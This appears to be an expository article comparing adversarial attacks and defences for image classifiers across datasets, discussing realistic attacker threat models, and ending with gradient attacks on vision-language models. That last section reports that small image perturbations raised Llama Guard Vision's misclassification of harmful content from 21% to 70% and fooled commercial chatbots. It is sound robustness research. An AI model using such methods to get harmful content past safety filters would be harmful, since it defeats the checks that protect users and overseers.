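Rounding can also let a small change in the L-infinity limit reverse the ranking of two defences. Schott and colleagues built a classifier that uses a separate generative model for each digit, and one version rounds the pixels first. The Madry network, which was trained with a limit of 0.3, does better than this version at that limit but worse at 0.35.

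A classifier can also keep the same label when it should change it. Someone could add grey strokes just below 0.5 to a digit until people read it as a different one, and rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 would erase the strokes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives examples of altered digits that people label differently from the originals, although each pair is identical to a model that thresholds its input. Such a model is robust to L-infinity changes of up to about 0.5, but it mislabels these altered digits because it gives them the same labels as the originals.

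### Attacks that change places

The ranking of attacks is no more stable than the ranking of defences. The table gives the mean L2 distortions that Rony and colleagues measured for untargeted attacks on undefended networks, with success rates below 100% in brackets. Carlini-Wagner ran with its full budget and DDN ran for 1,000 steps.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
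| MNIST, reference classifier | 1.396 | 1.424 | 1.969 (75.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's architecture | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.180 (99.7%) |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.509 (99.3%) |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.469 | 0.362 | 0.380 (98.5%) |

DDN's distortion is 2% higher than Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST but 23% lower on ImageNet. DeepFool, the worst of the three on MNIST, also beats Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet. Someone who chose an attack for ImageNet by its MNIST score would therefore have picked Carlini-Wagner, the worst of the three on ImageNet.

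Whether DDN or Carlini-Wagner does better depends on the network and the attacker's goal as well as the dataset. Their order reverses between the two CIFAR-10 networks. On the first, DDN does better when any wrong class will do, but Carlini-Wagner has the lower mean over all targets, at 0.280 against 0.287. A lead of a few percent on one network therefore doesn't predict which attack will do better on another. DDN's lead on ImageNet is larger, but Rony and colleagues kept the original settings for the long Carlini-Wagner runs, and those settings may suit ImageNet badly.

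The two forms of adversarial training did rank in the same order on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. At an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, training on DDN examples gave 67.6% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the Madry method. This is weak evidence that defence rankings carry over from MNIST, because only DDN training uses L2 perturbations, which gave it an advantage in both tests.

The Carlini-Wagner attack missed closer adversarial examples on MNIST, a weakness that mostly disappeared on CIFAR-10. Its mean distance was 23% above that of the closest examples found by any attack against the Madry network for MNIST, but only 5% above against the Madry network for CIFAR-10. Thresholding filters may have caused the larger gap on MNIST, since they flatten the gradient for pixels near black or white.

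### Ten detectors on two datasets

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, taken from seven papers, and broke all of them. They first used their ordinary L2 attack, which ignores the detector, and then changed its loss so that it had to fool both the classifier and the detector. The table shows how much more distortion the attack needed against each detector than against an unprotected network.

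| Detection method | Increase on MNIST | Increase on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | 85% | 0% |
| Disagreement under dropout | 85% | 95% |
| Separate detector network | 11% | 24% |
| Extra class for adversarial examples | 10% | 8% |
| Detector attached to inner layers | Not tested | 34% |
| The other five methods | 0% | 0% |

Kernel density estimation is the clearest case of a detection method that worked on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. It compares an image's values in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images that have the same label, and flags the image if its values are unusual. On MNIST it caught the ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples, and the attack had to raise the mean distortion from 2.05 to 3.81 to evade it, enough for people to start noticing the changes. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the original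 images. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the results differed between the two datasets.

Carlini and Wagner could explain the similar failure of another detector, which used principal component analysis. This method describes each image as a mixture of patterns and ranks the patterns by how much they vary across the training set. Adversarial digits contained far more of the lowest-ranked patterns than ordinary digits did, because MNIST images have a blank border. The top two rows are empty in 99.9% of digits, so the lowest-ranked patterns consist almost entirely of border pixels, which the attacks often changed. CIFAR-10 has no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference there. On MNIST, they could evade the detector by avoiding changes to those patterns.

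A defence can also look good because the network it protects was weak to begin with. One method kept only the 25 highest-ranked patterns of each digit, which made a small, fully connected network almost three times as robust, but still less robust than almost any ordinary convolutional network.

The dropout method runs the network many times, switching off random units each time, and flags an image if the answers disagree. It increased the distortion an attack needed by a larger percentage on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so MNIST did not exaggerate every method's benefit. But an attack on an unprotected CIFAR-10 network needed a distortion of only 0.169, so a 95% increase raised it to about 0.33. Carlini and Wagner found that the altered photographs were often still indistinguishable from the originals.

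Carlini and Wagner concluded that testing a defence on MNIST alone is not enough. Defences tested only on MNIST typically failed on CIFAR-10 in one of three ways: they could not produce an accurate classifier, they failed to detect even fast gradient sign examples, or they were weaker than the other defences. They recommended also testing on CIFAR-10, and on harder datasets such as ImageNet as defences improve.

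### Why a failure on MNIST counts for more than a success

Defending a classifier is easy on MNIST, so a defence meant for images in general should at least work there. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 proposed defences work on photographs. Nine of those 10 also pass a test on MNIST, and so do 45 of the other 90. A defence that passes then has a 9 in 54 chance of working on photographs, or about 17%, up from 10% before the test. A defence that fails has a 1 in 46 chance, or about 2%.

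This reasoning applies only to defences that claim to be general. Carlini and Wagner did not test the inner-layer detector on MNIST because it needs a residual network, and residual networks overfit badly on the digits. A defence that relies on colour or texture might fail on MNIST and still be useful for photographs.

Success on MNIST still has some value. Adversarial training worked on MNIST and then helped on CIFAR-10. At an L2 limit of 0.5, Rony and colleagues measured 0.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an undefended wide residual network and 56.1% for the adversarially trained Madry network. The MNIST result was a good reason to try adversarial training on photographs, but it could not show how accurate the classifiers would remain under attack.

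### What the benchmark assumes about attackers

In the benchmark, an attacker receives an image, knows everything about the classifier, and wins by changing the label with as small a perturbation as possible. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original. They found no compelling case. The realistic cases they found had looser rules:

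| What the attacker must produce | Example |
|---|---|
| A change to a given image that nobody can distinguish | None found |
| A changed image with the same content | Streaming a pay-per-view match past a copyright filter |
| Something that does not arouse suspicion | A disguise worn past a face recognition camera and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam, or malware that still runs |
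| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone with a fake face |

Pirates already evade copyright filters by cropping movies or recording a television screen, and their viewers do not mind. Even an attacker who benefits from a subtle change can usually make a more obvious one if the subtle one fails.

Gilmer and colleagues also consider machine reading of cheques, the closest thing MNIST has to a practical application. An attacker might alter the handwriting so that a machine reads a larger amount. But forgers already commit cheque fraud without fooling a network, and a bank employee who compared the transaction with the image of the cheque would quickly reverse the transaction.

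Gilmer and colleagues attacked the Madry network for digits without limiting the size of the changes. They altered the background freely, except for pixels within two steps of a bright one. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the network still classified it correctly. This attack required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six tries.

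An attacker who can choose the image may not need to alter it. A classifier with 99.5% accuracy misclassifies one test digit in 200, so an attacker submitting random digits would need about 200 tries on average to find an error. The Madry defence makes this attack easier, because its network is 98.53% accurate and the average falls to about 68 tries.

Whether a defence is worth its extra errors depends on how often attackers appear. In the tests by Rony and colleagues, the Madry network was 0.91 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered digits, but 26.5 points more accurate when attackers could use an L2 distance of 1.5. If a share $p$ of the images comes from such attackers, the two networks make equally many errors when

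$$26.5\,p = 0.91\,(1-p)$$

which gives a $p$ of about 3.3%. Below that share, the ordinary network makes fewer errors. The calculation treats all errors as equally costly and assumes that every attacker respects the limit.

Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, puts less weight on the number of errors. An attacker can do more harm with a rare error that is easy to find, easy to repeat and shared by many models than with frequent errors that are hard to predict. Gradient attacks often produce such errors, which is a reason to study these attacks even if the classifier also misclassifies some random test images.

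The benchmark also counts every wrong label as a success, whereas a real attacker wants a further result. Someone who alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it may only cause a person to review the photograph. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about attacks on stop signs. Researchers have fooled sign classifiers with stickers, but the stickers are clearly visible. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down is easier and works on any classifier, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

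### What attackers do to deployed systems

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the records of a commercial phishing detector for adversarial examples. Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, and in July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that might have been adversarial examples.

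The tricks on those 100 pages were simple, and none required a gradient. Phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped the logo or other parts of the image on 20. Some left out the name or the logo. Phishers have used tricks like these against text recognition for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove how an attacker made a given page. They also saw only pages that left the detector uncertain. A successful high-confidence adversarial example would never have reached the analysts, because the detector would have confidently accepted it. The study therefore shows that crude evasion is common, but not how rare gradient-based evasion is.

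Incident reports have the same limitation. The AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In conference slides, Apruzzese (2023) reported no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. But companies may not notice such attacks, or may not report them.

Deployed systems also have defences besides the classifier. Facebook checks a post for signs of automation, a fake or stolen account, and unusual behaviour before a content classifier evaluates it. The automation check alone would stop many attacks that query the classifier thousands of times. An attacker whose post disappears usually does not know which check caught it.

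The number of queries is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The winning team of two needed only 320 queries but submitted its last entry on day 42, after studying its rivals' progress. A solo entrant used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Query budgets in benchmarks such as AttackBench measure computation, not the skill and time these attacks took.

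For data other than images, the benchmark's distances may not make sense. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, point out that attacks designed for images, including Carlini-Wagner, often produce impossible records. A table might store one of three network protocols as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). An L2 attack could return (0.6, 0.5, 0), which doesn't represent any protocol. Changing one protocol to another sets one entry to 0 and another to 1, so the distance is always $\sqrt{2}$, even if the two protocols are very similar. Silva and colleagues' tool can round the results to valid records and gives less weight to attacks that produce implausible ones.

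Some recent work on intrusion detection, where software looks for attacks in network traffic, still holds that gradient attacks are impractical. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither see an intrusion detection model's gradients nor easily query it. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients, so it does not independently confirm their finding.

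### The case for assuming full access

Carlini and Wagner assume full access to the network partly because an attacker without it can train a substitute, attack that, and transfer the results. In their detector study, attacks transferred between two MNIST networks still succeeded 98% of the time. The mean L2 distortion was 5.1, about two and a half times the 2.05 for an attack with full access.

An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which tests transferred attacks, describes an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best one and repeats. The paper's gradient attack runs the same search but uses the gradient to choose which changes to try. If a gradient attack succeeds with a small change, an attacker without gradients may also find such a change, given enough tries.

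Attackers really do have full access to models whose weights anyone can download, and assuming full access is also sensible for a defender who cannot be sure that the weights will stay secret. But the benchmark still underestimates what attackers can do, because it forbids the large, obvious changes that most of them prefer. Assuming that they have full knowledge of the model does not make up for this, as the random lines on the Madry network's digits showed.

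### Attacks on vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, and attackers can alter those images. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, tested two such models with public weights, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, on 500 questions about photographs. They altered the photographs using projected gradient descent with full access to each model. The table shows the share of correct answers at different L-infinity limits on the image changes.

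| Model | Unaltered | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8% | 36.2% | 33.0% | 36.2% |

These drops are small for an attack with full access, and they probably understate the models' weakness. The run at 2/255 used only five steps. Llama also scored higher at 16/255 than at 8/255, although a larger limit should never help the model. With 500 questions, chance could explain that difference, but so could a poor search by the attack. The comparison between the models is also unreliable, because Llama's score on unaltered images was far below the 75.2% that Meta, its developer, had reported. Fox and colleagues suspect that their own prompts or image processing caused the gap.

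Earlier work they review found much larger effects. With changes of only 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein could control the captions written by OpenFlamingo, another open model. In 2023, Dong and colleagues tested altered images on commercial chatbots. The attacks succeeded on 22% of images for Google's Bard, 26% for Bing Chat, 45% for GPT-4V and 86% for ERNIE Bot.

The result closest to a realistic attack concerns Llama Guard Vision, Meta's filter for harmful prompts and images. Changes of at most 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that it misclassified from 21% to 70%. People have a clear motive to get harmful images past such a filter, and this one's weights are public. But an attacker would not need to keep the change small, and could also try cropping or blurring the image.

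All these models are at least about two years old, so the figures do not show how well the leading models of late 2026 resist such attacks. They do confirm the general warning from research on small classifiers that small changes to an image can fool an otherwise accurate network. None of these studies tested whether robustness scores on MNIST predicted which models or defences would resist attack. To find out, researchers would have to apply several defences already ranked on MNIST to the image-processing part of a vision-language model, attack each version, and compare the two rankings.
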